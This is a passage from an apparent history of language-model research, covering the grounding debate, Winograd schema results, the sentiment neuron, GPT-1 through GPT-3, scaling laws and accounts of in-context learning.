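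Language models can now easily answer the frisbee question. People have thrown many plates and written about plates, air and weight, so a model can use their experience without having any of its own. The fourth scope still matters for actually throwing the plate, and engineers who later used language models to direct robots had to connect them to other systems that could see and move.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, approached the matter from child development. They argued that human-like learning needs several ingredients:

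- intuitive physics, such as an infant's expectation that objects are solid and continue to exist
- intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs
- causal models, which explain events as well as predict them
- compositionality, the ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts
- learning to learn, which means using earlier tasks to learn new ones faster

Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A 2015 version of DeepMind's Atari agent played it for 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the score of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. People could also adopt new goals immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, while the agent would have needed retraining.

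Lake and colleagues thought language built on these abilities, which children have before they master it. This is mostly an argument for claim (b), and GPT-4 reversed the order by starting with language. They considered the objection that people have years of earlier experience and that a network with comparable pretraining might do as well. They agreed that people start with far more knowledge and took no position on where it came from, but they doubted that more data and computing power would be enough for an ordinary network to acquire it. GPT-4 is evidence against that doubt, but much weaker evidence against the list of ingredients, because a model may have learned some of them from text.

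### A simulated agent that learns words

DeepMind had meanwhile built the kind of learner that proponents of these arguments favoured. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction, such as "pencil", "red", "striped" or "larger", from a vocabulary of 59 words. The agent saw the room as pixels and had 300 steps to pick an object. It earned +1 if the object matched the word and −1 if it didn't.

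With RL alone, the agent learned nothing in millions of episodes, because rewards came too rarely. Hermann and colleagues then also trained it to predict the next image from the current one and its own action, and to predict the words of the instruction from what it saw. It learned fastest when it did both and also predicted rewards.

The trained agent could follow new combinations of familiar words, such as a colour and a shape it had never seen together. An agent that already knew 20 object names also learned 20 more faster than one that knew only two. But the trained agent needed four increasingly difficult lessons to learn to fetch an object from a particular room.

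These words were grounded in the plainest sense, since the agent could go and find a pencil. The experiment is also good evidence that action and reward were not enough on their own, even in a room with two objects. Most of the learning signal had to come from prediction, as in LeCun's cake analogy. Hermann and colleagues trained their agent to predict images and a few words, and OpenAI soon got much further by training models to predict only text.

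### How the predictions turned out

The Winograd schema was a carefully designed test of common sense. Terry Winograd, who built an early language-understanding program, gave the original example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader seems to need some knowledge of councils and protests to tell who "they" are. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a set of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test, and tried to choose ones that simple word statistics could not solve.

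The best program in the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge got 58%. On the standard set of 273 questions, where guessing gets half right, GPT-2 reached 71% in 2019 and GPT-3 reached 88% in 2020. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) dates the defeat to 2019, when language models with extra training on similar problems passed 90%. The presence of test questions in the training data explains little of this improvement. Brown and colleagues found 132 of the questions in GPT-3's training data, but its score was only 2.6 points lower on the rest.

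More seriously, word associations gave away some of the answers after all. WinoGrande, a 2019 collection of about 44,000 similar questions, used software to filter out many of the easy ones, and GPT-3 scored only 70% on it when given no examples. Scores on the original schemas had therefore overstated what the early models knew. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people.

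The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd challenge, wrote less formal tests. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), Marcus gave GPT-2 an unfinished sentence about what you start when you drop matches on kindling and logs in a fireplace. GPT-2 completed it with "ick". For a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the new total as seventeen. Later that year, in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a very thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and sniffs it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and is "now dead". Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about.

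In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander put both sets of questions to a newer version of GPT-3, which got most of them right. Marcus and Davis reasonably objected that the questions had been online for two years, and that a model can get one example right while remaining unreliable on others like it. But they had presented the mistakes as signs of a basic flaw in this kind of system, and training a similar model a little further should not reduce a basic flaw so much.

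On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains something so obvious. Bisk and colleagues had already raised the same concern, using the term "reporting bias" for people's tendency not to write down what everybody already knows.

GPT-4 could do this easily a year later, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). GPT-4 had also learned from images, but these don't seem to have been essential. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) asked an early text-only version how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it sensibly suggested spreading the eggs out in a square on the book. A model can probably learn LeCun's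 rule without anyone writing it down, because stories about spilled trays and moving trains depend on it. This test is weaker evidence against LeCun's wider view that text is a poor source of detailed physical knowledge, because a verbal question doesn't reveal whether a system could catch a falling egg.

### What would count as meaning

These results bear mainly on claim (b). The philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment illustrates why they don't settle claim (a). In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle assumed that the answers were perfect and argued that there was still no understanding, so no exam result could refute him. Bender and Koller took a riskier position by predicting failures. Someone can drop those predictions and keep their definition of meaning, but then the lack of meaning no longer explains anything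 about what a model can do. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) still held, a year after GPT-4, that symbols "have to be grounded in experience".

One reply is that meaning doesn't require a link to the world. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. Someone can have the concept of a widow without having met one, by knowing that a widow was once married, has lost her spouse and may be grieving. A model could learn such roles from text. On this account, researchers must examine how the model's internal states relate to each other to find out whether it has learned them, as later probing experiments tried to do.

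Coelho Mollo and Millière object that many different networks of concepts can be equally coherent, so something besides coherence has to tie a network to our world. Suppose "left" and "right" were swapped in every text ever written. The relations between words would stay the same, but "left" and "right" would each refer to the wrong side.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could still think, for instance about mathematics or its own existence. If so, a model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it lacks thought or understanding, though the argument doesn't show that any existing model has them. Kenneth Aizawa made a related point about bodies at a 2022 workshop described in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022). HeLpointed out that patients temporarily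 paralysed by a drug can remain fully conscious and go on thinking. Another participant noted that people with locked-in syndrome, a similar condition, had developed their abilities through earlier contact with the world. The experts at the workshop were divided over whether a body is necessary, so there was no consensus on this even before GPT-4.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that meaning requires a link to the world but think text can supply it. Most people have never come near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because their words connect, through other speakers, to people who have. A language model's words could connect to the world in the same way. Giving a model cameras and limbs would not automatically connect it to the world any better. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on recordings of everything that millions of people saw, heard and did, which would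 still only be predicting recordings, just as a language model predicts text.

But they argue that a representation needs more than a causal link. It must also be capable of being wrong about the world, and a base model is judged only on whether it predicted the next token. They think the missing standard comes mainly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the later training that rewards a model according to which answers people prefer. When people prefer true answers, the model acquires the function of stating facts and can fail at it. They think a base model may also acquire this function in limited areas if its prompt sets a factual task. So on this theory, RL did matter for meaning, though it needed no body or simulated world. A weakness of the theory is that people reward what they believe to be true, so RLHF holds the model to the facts only as far as those people know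 them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming that models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what their kind of grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Such grounding would at least answer Harnad's question of how symbols could have a meaning of their own, but it leaves claim (a) open for anyone who thinks understanding requires more than reference.

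Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, shift the question towards claim (c). They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Language models show that prediction needs no grounding. The other three need it because an agent must be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones and see what its actions change, but a digital environment can provide that grounding. Their example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online by selling code and small services, tracking which methods pay best. A person handles bank transfers and identity checks on its instructions.

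This is a good argument against requiring a body. The argument for requiring grounding, like Sutton's objection to language models, depends much more on how one defines intelligence.

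## 2017–2019: GPT-2 performs tasks it was not trained for

For most of the 2010s, researchers used text prediction to build components of larger systems. A language model might help a speech recogniser choose between phrases that sound alike, or supply word representations to another program that did the task. Between 2017 and 2019, a small group at OpenAI, with Alec Radford doing much of the work, came to think that a good enough predictor could do the task itself.

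### The sentiment neuron

In April 2017, four months after releasing Universe, OpenAI published *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). Researchers there had spent a month training a network on four graphics chips to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network had 4,096 units, each holding a number that changes as the network processes text. Nobody had labelled the reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but when the researchers used those numbers to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, a single unit held almost all the information they needed.

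The unit's value shifted sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", but it also responded to whole phrases. In a sentence ending "got lost in the film", it moved towards the negative at "lost" and further by the end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews of that kind, so the unit was affecting its predictions. This makes sense because information about whether a reviewer liked a blender helps the network predict whether "I will" continues with "buy another" or "send it back".

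A simple classifier built on the network scored 91.8% on a standard sentiment test, where the previous best was 90.2%. With only 232 labelled examples, it matched systems that had used 6,920. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "very surprised". The method worked less well on long documents and on text unlike reviews, and the researchers still needed some labelled examples to turn the units learned through prediction into a classifier.

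In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever recalled that OpenAI had started with two big ideas. One was RL, which led to the Dota project. The other was that compressing data very well requires finding its hidden structure. Prediction and compression are closely related because a text can be stored in few bits if a model gives it a high probability. Sutskever saw the sentiment neuron as evidence that the second idea worked. He said the hard part had been realising that next-token prediction was "a worthwhile goal at all".

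### GPT-1

OpenAI's next model, GPT-1, used the Transformer, a 2017 network design that handles long passages better than earlier designs. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) described the model, which had 117 million parameters and was pretrained on over 7,000 unpublished books, including many romances and fantasy novels. The researchers then fine-tuned it separately for each task by training it further on labelled examples.

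GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets, often beating systems designed for a single task. On a test of choosing the right ending to a short story, it raised the best score from 77.6% to 86.5%. Much of its success came from pretraining, without which its average score on eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. But GPT-1 was not yet generally competent, because it needed separate training for every task.

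A side experiment on the model before fine-tuning mattered more for what came next. To judge whether a sentence was positive, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability of following. They devised similar tricks for other tasks, and scores rose steadily as pretraining went on. They suggested that the model was learning the tasks because this helped it predict text.

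### Tasks hidden in web text

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was a larger test of this idea. It had nearly the same design as GPT-1 but 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted training text on as many subjects as possible, but found that much of the text in large automatic collections of web pages was unintelligible. They therefore relied on the judgement of people using Reddit, a discussion site, and collected only pages from links that had received at least 3 "karma", a score based on other users' votes. The resulting dataset, WebText, had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

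"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" argues that a system for one task has to estimate p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system might have to translate an English sentence or summarise it, so it has to estimate p(output | input, task). Researchers had often built the task into the network's design, but people normally specify tasks in words. Web text also contains many examples of tasks being done. One page in WebText quotes somebody who hates the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French", followed by "parfum". A model can predict that last word reliably only if it can translate "perfume". Similarly, people often end a long post with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a summary.

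The argument also has a mathematical version. Suppose a training text consists of an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation. The total loss has two parts:

L(whole text) = L(instruction and English) + L(French)

When a text contains a sentence followed by its translation, ordinary training for translation reduces only the prediction error on the translation, while next-token prediction reduces the total error on both. A model that gives the correct probabilities everywhere minimises both errors, so a perfect predictor of such texts would also be the best possible translator of them. An imperfect model, however, may reduce its total error more by improving its English than by learning to translate. In preliminary experiments, Radford and Wu's team found that large enough models did learn tasks through next-token prediction, but much more slowly than with direct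 training.

Radford and Wu's team also considered learning through interaction. In 2016 the researcher Jason Weston had shown that a program could learn to answer questions in conversation without any reward, by predicting what its teacher would say. The team found this attractive but worried that relying on dialogue was "overly restrictive", since the internet already held a vast amount of information that a model could use without talking to anyone. With its earlier Universe project, OpenAI had bet on interaction instead.

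To have GPT-2 do a task, a user writes the beginning of a document in which the task's answer would naturally come next. For translation, the prompt might be:

> good morning = bonjour
> thank you very much = merci beaucoup
> where is the station? =

If the model has picked up the pattern, its most likely continuation is "où est la gare ?". The model's weights do not change. For summaries, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, let GPT-2 write 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. They called these tests zero-shot because GPT-2 had not been trained on the tasks. The translation test would later be called few-shot because its prompt included examples.

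### Strong and weak results

GPT-2 did best on tests that closely resembled its training. It set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, in some cases beating models trained on text from the same source as the test. The compilers of the eighth dataset had shuffled its sentences, which made long context useless. Researchers often report such results as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely words. On LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, GPT-2 cut the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6.

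Larger models scored better. The table also includes a test in which the model chooses a missing name in a children's book from ten options, and WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Lower perplexity is better.

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | Missing names | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 35.1 | 83.4% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 15.6 | 87.1% | 26.4 |
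| 762 million | 60.1% | 10.9 | 88.0% | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million (GPT-2) | 63.2% | 8.6 | 89.1% | 17.5 |
| Previous best | 59.2% | 99.8 | 82.3% | 18.3 |

GPT-2's LAMBADA accuracy depended on a filter that excluded very common words. Without the filter, it often predicted a word that could continue the sentence but not end it, and it scored only 53%. People get over 95%, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). On the Winograd schemas, the common-sense questions about pronouns, GPT-2 scored 71%, which was 7 points above the previous record but well below the 92% or more that people score.

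Overlap between the test and training data explains little of GPT-2's performance. Only one Winograd schema appeared in WebText, the training set, in a context that gave away the answer, and excluding every LAMBADA passage that overlapped with WebText lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

The results were much weaker on tasks that people might actually want done:

- **Reading comprehension:** GPT-2 scored 55 on questions about a document, where people score 89. This equalled or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on over 127,000 examples. But GPT-2 often used simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document.
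- **Summarisation:** its summaries scored 21.4 for overlap with human ones. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the first three sentences scored 31.6. GPT-2 got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. Without "TL;DR:" its score fell to 15.0, so the phrase did tell the model what kind of text to produce.
- **Translation:** from English to French, GPT-2 did slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. From French to English it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples.
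- **Factual questions:** it answered 4.1% correctly, while systems that could look things up got 30 to 50%. It knew who wrote *The Origin of Species*, but named Montana as the state on Montana's western border.

The translation score still surprised the researchers because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from WebText, which contained only about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. The factual questions were also harder than they look. Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, answered 14 out of 100 correctly and felt he should have known three more.

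On these questions, the smallest model did no better than a program that gives one fixed answer to every "who" question, another to every "where" question, and so on. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many correctly as the smallest model. A researcher with only the smallest model would have had little reason to think that predicting text could teach a system to answer questions, which may be one reason so few people expected what came later. The GPT-2 team called the result suggestive as research but "far from use-able" in practice.

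### The detective story

Sutskever, an author of both GPT papers, had a more ambitious reason to expect improvement. In 2019 he told The New Yorker that if a machine like GPT-2 could predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". He gave his best-known illustration to Huang in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release. On the last page of a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and a trail of clues, the detective gathers everyone together and names the criminal. To predict that name well, a reader has to have followed the plot.

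The general argument is that text is, in Sutskever's words, "a projection of the world". What people write depends on what they know, want and see around them. A model can predict the easy words from surface patterns, but to keep improving it has to represent more and more of what produced the text.

A calculation shows both why this is plausible and why it might fail. With eight equally likely suspects, a model that can only guess has a loss of 3 bits on the name, while a model that has worked out the answer and gives it a 90% probability has a loss of only 0.15 bits. That is a big improvement on one token, but it reduces the average loss over a novel of 100,000 tokens by less than 0.00003 bits. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay on GPT-3, puts GPT-2's average loss on WebText at about 3.3 bits per token. Training has to pick out the tiny gain from reasoning among much larger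 gains from spelling, vocabulary and style.

Branwen found the argument "logically impeccable" but had never been convinced by it. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but the argument did not show that a real model could reach that loss. It might need more text than exists, an impossibly large network, or a different design. It might also keep absorbing facts and phrases without ever learning to reason. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively at what point the method would start to work. The argument contains no such estimate, and the scaling laws of 2020 provided only part of one, because they predicted the loss but not what a model could do at a given loss.

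It also assumes that following the plot is the easiest way to predict the culprit's name. A model might do fairly well by choosing the least suspicious character, or it might have memorised the ending from a review. These shortcuts work less well as the texts become more varied, but researchers would need experiments to find out how much variety is enough.

Sutskever was optimistic partly because of an analogy with the brain. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he assumed that artificial neurons may not be very different from biological ones. If so, a large network that predicts words very well might be doing something similar to what people do when they speak. This makes success more plausible but leaves open how large the network has to be.

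He also answered the objection that text leaves out too much of the world. Networks trained only on text represent red as closer to orange than to blue, because information about colours "slowly leaks in through text". A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and so needs other sources, but a model can learn from trillions. Sutskever still thought a model would learn more, and faster, with vision. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he extended the argument to abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text. He said a model that understands what makes people think and act as they do could, to some extent, work out what an imaginary person with much greater ability would do.

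### Reactions in 2019

OpenAI at first released only the smallest GPT-2 model, saying that people could use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), a New Yorker article, reports that critics called this a publicity stunt. The samples OpenAI published also led people to disagree about what GPT-2 was.

Scott Alexander was among those who saw GPT-2 as a step towards general intelligence. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, he discussed a battle scene that GPT-2 wrote in the style of *The Lord of the Rings*, which was inconsistent about whether there were one or two Rings. He thought the scene read like a dream because the brain is also a prediction machine, which learns concepts such as "bird" because they help it predict what it will hear and see next. If so, GPT-2 could be incoherent and still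 be an early version of the right kind of system.

Others paid more attention to the incoherence. OpenAI's most famous sample was a news story about the discovery of unicorns in the Andes. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin pointed out that the story gives the animals a single distinctive horn and then, in the next sentence, four, which a skimming reader can easily miss. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on The New Yorker's archive and had it continue a 1950 profile of Ernest Hemingway, Seabrook at first overlooked a tiny cow and a puddle of red gravy in the front yard, because he assumed that anyone who wrote so well would know better. GPT-2's fluency, unlike a human writer's, was not good evidence that it understood the subject.

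Marcus, whose simple tests GPT-2 had failed, rejected Sutskever's argument in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He held that prediction is only one part of comprehension, since people constantly understand sentences they could not have predicted. This shows that understanding doesn't require good prediction, but it doesn't refute Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction requires understanding. Marcus's better point was that GPT-2 itself could predict that a number should come next without keeping track of how many trophies were on the table.

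He treated GPT-2 as a test of the philosopher John Locke's view that the mind starts out nearly blank and learns almost everything from experience. He wrote that this view had been given "every advantage in the world" and had so far failed, so it was time to consider investing in other approaches. But the GPT-2 paper gave reasons to think the test was not over. Even the largest model was still underfitting WebText, meaning it had not yet learned all it could from the data, and its predictions were still improving with further training. OpenAI also expected more data and computing power to improve the model's performance on the tasks, but in 2019 it presented this only as a hypothesis.

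## 2020–2022: GPT-3, scaling laws and learning from examples in the prompt

In 2019 OpenAI had only hypothesized that a larger GPT-2 would do better. By May 2020 its researchers had a formula for how well larger models predict text. They had also trained GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and its predictions improved about as much as the formula implied. They couldn't use the formula to work out what GPT-3 would be able to do, and they still expected text prediction on its own to reach a limit.

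### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web text and compared their losses. As long as a model had enough text and enough training, its loss depended on its size in a simple way:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, not counting those that encode tokens and their positions, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. The loss is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. Researchers call a fitted formula like this a scaling law.

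The formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats per token for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 for GPT-3's 175 billion, which is about 30% lower. Each doubling in size lowers the loss by only about 5%, so halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large.

The details of the design mattered much less than size. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amounts of text and computation. They saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off, although it must do so before the loss reaches zero. This was good evidence that a language model's predictions would keep improving without a new design or a new kind of training.

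But the formula predicts only the loss, not the size at which a model can add, translate or pass an exam. Two models can have the same loss even if one is better at spelling and the other at arithmetic. Knowing that the loss fell from 3.3 to 2.3 bits isn't enough to tell whether a model can follow the plot of a detective novel.

Kaplan's team also advised that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which DeepMind had trained with the same amount of computation but only 300 billion tokens.

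### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, of which about 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from an enlarged version of WebText, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens to see what effect size had. The loss stayed close to a power law over a further hundredfold increase in computation.

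OpenAI's researchers tested each GPT-3 model with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one (one-shot) and with many (few-shot). The few-shot prompts included as many examples as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once, usually between 10 and 100.

The table gives few-shot scores, in percent, on four tasks. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz. In the symbols task, the model had to recover a word from a version with a random punctuation mark or space between its letters. In ANLI, it had to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ANLI questions were chosen to be hard for language models, and guessing gets a third of them right.

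| Parameters | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | Symbols | ANLI (round 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 32.5 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 33.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 71.2 | 100.0 | 67.2 | 36.8 |

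Knowledge of trivia grew steadily with model size, and GPT-3 did slightly better than a system trained for such quizzes that could search 21 million documents. Accuracy on addition hardly improved across the six smallest models, then rose from 12% to 100% over the last two increases in size. On ANLI, GPT-3 still scored close to chance, although it was more than a thousand times as large as the smallest model.

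GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, scoring 49.4% where guessing gets 50%. But it correctly answered 65% of analogy questions of the kind once used in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, compared with an average of 57% for college applicants. People who read short news articles could tell whether GPT-3 or a human had written them only 52% of the time.

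One network did all this without being trained separately for any of the tasks, which game-playing agents had not been able to do. But its competence was very uneven. It got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right and could almost never reverse the letters of a word. Reversing words is hard partly because a token often covers several letters, so the model has to work out how a word is spelled before it can rearrange it.

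### In-context learning

Suppose a user gives a model this prompt:

> dengar = garden
> owwind = window
> anetpl =

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 10,000 puzzles that involved moving letters from the front of a string to the back until they formed a word, such as turning "netpla" into "planet". GPT-3 solved 4% from an instruction alone, 22% with one example and 38% with a hundred. The smallest model solved only 5% with a hundred examples. Picking up a task from the prompt in this way, while the model's weights stay fixed, is called in-context learning. Averaged over 42 tests, scores with several examples rose faster with model size than scores with none, so larger models seemed to make better use of the examples.

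Reinforcement learning researchers had tried to produce something similar directly, which they called meta-learning, or learning to learn. In 2016 a group that included Sutskever developed RL², or "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow stage adjusted a network's weights over many related tasks, such as navigating different mazes. The network kept its memory between attempts at the same maze, so after training it could explore an unfamiliar maze and then use what it had found, without changing its weights further.

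Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose team also worked on this, came to think that learning to learn was unavoidable when RL trains a system with memory on a series of related tasks. "You can't stop it," he said in a remark quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. GPT-3 suggests that the reward was not essential. Web pages contain many series of similar items, such as glossaries, tables and exercises with answers, and a model predicts the later items better if it uses the earlier ones. Next-token prediction therefore trained GPT-3 on a huge variety of small learning problems that nobody had to design.

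The resemblance is limited because an RL² agent chooses where to go in the maze, so it also learns how to get the information it needs, while GPT-3 only used the examples a person put in its prompt. In-context learning showed that a model could learn from text how to adapt to new tasks, which is relevant to claim (b), but it was much weaker evidence on claim (c), about pursuing goals over many steps.

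There are several accounts of how in-context learning works. According to one, the model can already do the task, and the examples only help it to identify which task the user means. In probability terms,

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

If a prompt begins with "2 = 4", the task could be doubling or squaring. If the next line is "3 = 9", doubling no longer fits, and nearly all the probability moves to squaring. Nobody programs this calculation into the network, but approximating it helps the network predict varied text.

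Some of GPT-3's results fit this account well. On LAMBADA, where GPT-2 had often chosen words that could not end the sentence, many examples raised GPT-3's score by 10 points, but a single example lowered it by about 4, presumably because one was not enough to make the pattern clear. Translation must also depend on knowledge GPT-3 already had, since nobody can learn French from the 64 pairs of sentences in the prompt.

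A second account is that the model does learn from the examples, but stores the results temporarily. A Transformer's attention mechanism brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of each new one. *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that this information acts as "fast weights", which change how the network handles the rest of the prompt much as training would. In a stronger version, attention carries out the equivalent of a few steps of ordinary training on the examples. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 probably did learn to unscramble words from the examples, since it could barely do so from an instruction alone and the web is unlikely to contain many such puzzles.

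The third account concerns components called induction heads, which search the earlier text for the current token and make the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. If "Farida Okonjo" has appeared once, for instance, an induction head makes "Okonjo" a more likely prediction after the next "Farida". A component that matched similar items as well as identical ones could help with few-shot tasks, though unscrambling "anetpl" into "planet" takes more than copying.

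These accounts can all be partly true. Brown and colleagues expected the balance between learning and recognition to vary by task, and noted that it is also unclear how much people learn from scratch.

### The limits that OpenAI expected

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper on GPT-3, concludes in its limitations section that scaling up pure prediction is "likely to hit limits" and that a different approach will probably have to supplement it. Radford and Sutskever co-wrote the paper. This passage is the best evidence that the builders of these models, as well as their critics, doubted that predicting text would be enough.

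Brown and colleagues gave three reasons:

- Training gives every token equal weight, although some are much more important to get right than others.
- Useful systems, such as virtual assistants, may need to take actions towards a goal, and predicting text may be the wrong way to think about this.
- A model trained on text has no experience of video or the physical world, so it lacks a great deal of context. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

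"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, suggested learning a model's objective from people, training the model further with reinforcement learning, and adding images to provide grounding. It also noted that GPT-3 had processed far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, and suggested that contact with the physical world might help models learn from less text.

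These reasons are close to the doubts of the grounding researchers and of Silver and colleagues, but Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, drew a different practical conclusion. Bisk and colleagues had written that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward, and the GPT-3 team replied that this path was "still promising". They expected prediction to form the base of a capable system and other methods to improve it. OpenAI went on to add images, human feedback and RL to GPT-4, so its success could show only how much these additions contributed, not that they were unnecessary.

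The GPT-3 team also had a more specific explanation for the poor scores on Word in Context and ANLI. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, and they thought comparing two sentences might require a model that could use the words on both sides of a gap. They proposed training such a model at GPT-3's size. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance on Word in Context. Even researchers who believed in scaling had blamed the method for a failure that a larger model of the same kind could overcome.

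Others doubted that scaling was the best route even for text-only tasks. Komatsuzaki (2020) argued in *Current Limitations of Language Models* that larger models would still do poorly at some tasks unless they could retrieve documents, because much smaller models with retrieval already beat them. GPT-3's quiz results partly support this. Its narrow win over a retrieval system on TriviaQA was an exception. On Natural Questions, which asks about finer details from Wikipedia, it scored 30% against the same system's 45%. Retrieval was a more efficient way to supply facts than adding parameters, but this is little evidence about whether larger models would reason better.

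### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen drew a much bolder conclusion from the same results. *The Scaling Hypothesis* defines the strong scaling hypothesis as the claim that researchers need only find a network design that works at any size and train ever larger versions on varied data. More sophisticated behaviour would then appear by itself, because it becomes the easiest way to do well on all that data. The essay, which Branwen has revised since 2020, gives several reasons for this view.

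One argument concerns memorisation. A network learns the easiest patterns first, and storing the answers to a few sums is easier than learning to add. But there are a million possible sums of two numbers below 1,000, and the web contains many other kinds of addition. At some point, a general procedure takes up less of the network than a list of answers and predicts better. Branwen expected the same to happen with reasoning and with learning from examples.

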